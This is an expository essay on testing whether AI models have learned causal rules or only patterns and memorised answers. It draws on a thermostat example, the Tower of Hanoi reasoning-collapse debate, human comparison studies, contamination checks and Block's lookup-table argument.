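The lookup table fails on an unusually cold day but the cold-room rule doesn't, so the rule would get a perfect score on a test that only changed the weather, even though it is wrong. Both fail when the heater is forced on or off, but that doesn't show which of them produced the wrong answer. In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) lists treating good predictions of passive recordings as evidence about interventions as a mistake. Kim's suggested tests include substituting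 actions that were absent from training.

A system that answers 19 when someone forces the heater on may still have learned everything it could from the logs. A fairer test would add to the logs a few hours in which an engineer overrode the thermostat. One such hour is enough to choose between these two rules. If the room started at 19 degrees and ended at 20 while it was 9 outside, the heater must have warmed it. Language models have an advantage because their training text describes heaters, so testers who want to know what a model learned from the logs can call the heater "device Q".

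### Building the questions

Questions work best in matched pairs that differ in one respect, such as the same cold room with the heater forced on and forced off. Difficult arithmetic or wording affects both versions, so the difference between the answers isolates the effect of the heater. All three systems get the fourth row of the table right, but the row is still useful because a system that adds 2 degrees whenever it reads "forced on" would count the heater twice and answer 19.

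A test needs to vary its questions both in ways that should change the answer and in ways that shouldn't, because a system that changed its answer every time could do well on a test with only the first kind. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, wrote three variants of each kind for every question in a test of everyday reasoning. One question begins "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around" and asks where the painting is now. Changing "North" to "South" should change the answer, but changing the painting to a mountain shouldn't.

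Testers also need to check that the system read the question correctly, as Wu and colleagues did in their altered tasks. Here they could ask whether the heater is on. If the system answers no, it has misread the question, and 19 is the right answer under that reading. For longer tasks, accuracy on the first step can serve as the check. Sinha and colleagues used it to show that most of their models could do a single step of the running-total task before they went wrong on later steps.

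If the network's parameters are public, testers can also change its activations directly. Suppose it predicts 19 degrees for a room at 20 degrees with the heater off and 10 degrees outside. Testers find the activations that represent the heater and switch them to "on", without changing the question. A network that uses the heater rule should now predict 21. They could instead lower only the represented room temperature to 16. The heater rule then gives 15.4 and the cold-room rule 17.4. As a control, an edit of the same size in a random direction should have no such effect. This kind of test can reveal an internal model even when the network's answers are wrong, as it did for the taxi network.

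### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A model's failure can be misleading when a test demands something besides the ability it is supposed to measure. The best-known dispute about this began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

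On every puzzle, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzle passed a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them a procedure for solving the puzzle made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the test. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so a model that correctly said so would have scored zero. The Hanoi answers could also exceed the 64,000-token limit, since 13 disks take some 82,000 tokens at about 10 tokens a move. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one correctly, though he ran only a few trials.

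The revised version of the Apple paper leaves out the impossible crossings and towers of more than 12 disks, and keeps its conclusion. Neither impossible puzzles nor the token limit explains most of the remaining failures. A tower of eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the first error typically came around move 40. Models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. Stopping early would produce a short list of legal moves. *BeyondBench* (2025) shows Qwen3-4B, a small model, failing differently. With seven disks, its first 22 moves were correct, but it then illegally put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It claimed to have finished after 63 moves, when the puzzle needs at least 127.

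Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the model for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable versions of River Crossing, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs.

The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the boat for 100 pairs held four people. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings but no further planning. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Puzzle length is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had also argued.

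### Is a sudden collapse a sign of recall?

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) reason that as puzzles grow, a model following a real procedure should get worse gradually, while one matching patterns should fail abruptly. They report sudden collapses on nine puzzles, in tests that included newer models such as GPT-5 Pro.

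The Tower of Hanoi is a counterexample, because occasional slips would produce an abrupt collapse even in a system that knows the procedure perfectly. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a system that slips on 1% of moves will solve five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and nine disks 0.6% of the time. Utsho and colleagues give the same formula for compounding errors when they describe the puzzle.

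But slips at a constant rate don't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first error with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with twelve. At a constant rate, the first error would come about equally late in both. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models did badly at River Crossing because large examples of it are rare on the web. That would point towards recall, but they couldn't check the training data.

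One way to separate slips from ignorance is to ask for a single move at a time and take a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, sampled answers to each step until one was k votes ahead. If the right answer has probability p and there is one rival, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote is wrong about once in 96 million steps. Meyerson and colleagues completed a 20-disk tower, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They report that fairly small models without long reasoning are enough. Because they had divided the task into single moves beforehand, the result is evidence that models can carry out the steps, but not that they can plan them.

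Voting only helps if the right answer is the most common one. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, supplied the strategy for two puzzles and asked for one move at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces swap places, most moves were easy, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. Because of those moves, voting never produced a full solution with 13 pieces on each side. When the model also predicted eight moves ahead at points where its answers disagreed, it succeeded 76% of the time.

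Testers should ask the same question several times. Scattered errors look like slips, while an error that recurs at the same position suggests that the model has a gap in what it learned or misapplies a rule. Even then, the gap may be narrow. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with largely different moves, so those moves weren't simply the hardest part of the puzzle.

A better Hanoi test might start from a randomly scrambled legal position and ask for the next move. Twenty disks have about 3.5 billion legal positions, and most of them never occur in the standard solution, so a memorised list of moves would be of little use. Asking for only one move also prevents errors from accumulating.

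### People make the same kinds of mistakes

People are a natural standard of comparison, but they reason less consistently than designers of such tests tend to assume. Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios, each with two possible answers. People were right 71% of the time. In one scenario, Ali turns on the stove while a drink or dish is on the table, and the question is whether the item on the table gets warmer or colder. With coffee on the table, 79% of people correctly chose "colder", but with stew, fewer than 1% did.

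Inattention doesn't explain these errors well. People in a second group who saw the questions they had missed again tended to repeat the mistake, and some wrote justifications for it. Many of the same questions were hard for models. A few models scored higher than people overall, with DeepSeek-R1 at 90% and GPT-5.2 at 87%, but their pattern of errors was less like that of people.

The researchers then examined Gemma-4-12b, whose answers best matched people's. Some of its attention heads, the parts that draw on earlier words in the prompt, responded mainly to content, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain. Others responded to the structure of the situation, such as north or south. Switching off the content-sensitive heads made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the others had less effect. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models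 both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning.

This is stronger evidence about Gemma than about people, because nobody switched off any part of a human brain. Some of the human errors may also be sensible readings of an odd question. When a story mentions a stew and a stove, someone is usually heating the stew, much as a number in a school problem usually matters. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the scenarios are somewhat ambiguous, and they don't claim that people lack abstract causal models. People can often see their mistake when they stop to think.

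Human scores can therefore settle whether a question is clear and how hard it is for people. They also show that irrelevant content changes people's answers, so critics who make the common argument that a system with this flaw cannot be reasoning at all must say the same of people. But human scores can't establish how a machine reached its answer. A model that scores 71% may have made the same mistakes as people for different reasons, and a model that scores 100% may have memorised the answers.

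### Has the model seen the test?

Human scores can also help detect training on the test. Shojaee and colleagues compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 problems, which suggests they were no harder, but the models did worse. A likely reason is that some of the 2024 problems had been in the models' training data. This evidence is only suggestive, since the two competitions had different entrants and problems.

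A stronger check uses questions written after the model's training ended and matched in difficulty to the published ones. In the heater test, a program can choose new temperatures each time and calculate the answers from the formula. New numbers are not enough if the model was trained on the same template, so testers should also keep some kinds of change private, such as the second heater. A much lower score on the private questions than on equally hard published ones suggests that the published score came partly from recall.

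Lawsen's programming test has a related weakness, because a model could write the Tower of Hanoi program from memory. The program is a standard exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that it is probably in the models' training data. Testers could change the rule so that disks may move only between neighbouring pegs. Moving three disks from one end to the other then takes 26 moves instead of 7, and the usual program makes illegal moves. A model that wrote a correct program for the new rule would give better evidence that it understood the puzzle, even if it couldn't list a thousand moves without a mistake. Testers must also make sure that the answer comes from the model, since in one ARC experiment the hand-built harness evidently supplied it.

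### Block's machine and the size of the table

The extreme case of this problem is a machine Ned Block imagined, which stores a reply for every possible conversation up to some length. It would pass any conversation test within that length, even one full of new scenarios and altered premises, because its programmers would have already written the replies. Block argued that all the intelligence in those replies belongs to the programmers.

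The usual reply is that no such table could exist. Suppose the tester has only ten sensible choices for each word. A tester who types 100 words can then produce 10¹⁰⁰ different conversations, and the table would need replies for all of them, but the observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that can handle so many conversations must work out its replies from something much smaller than the table.

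Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible. If a lookup table could in principle behave intelligently, then intelligence can't be defined as behaving that way. He seems right about the definition. But someone testing a real system wants to know what probably produced the answers, and for that the size of the table matters a great deal.

The argument from size works only if the test draws on far more questions than the system can store. The answers to a public test with 1,000 questions fit in a table with 1,000 entries, which any language model can store. The single room above would also fit in a small table. But if a house has ten rooms, and each can be at any of 16 temperatures with its heater on or off, there are 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations for each outdoor temperature. At one byte per combination, the table would take up more than a million gigabytes. By Morris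 and colleagues' estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes.

Random questions about the house would therefore rule out a complete table, but the model might still be using a shorter method that isn't the right rule. If no heat passes between rooms, ten tables with 32 entries each would be enough for any one outdoor temperature. The cold-room rule is shorter still, and the testers could detect it only by forcing the heaters on or off.
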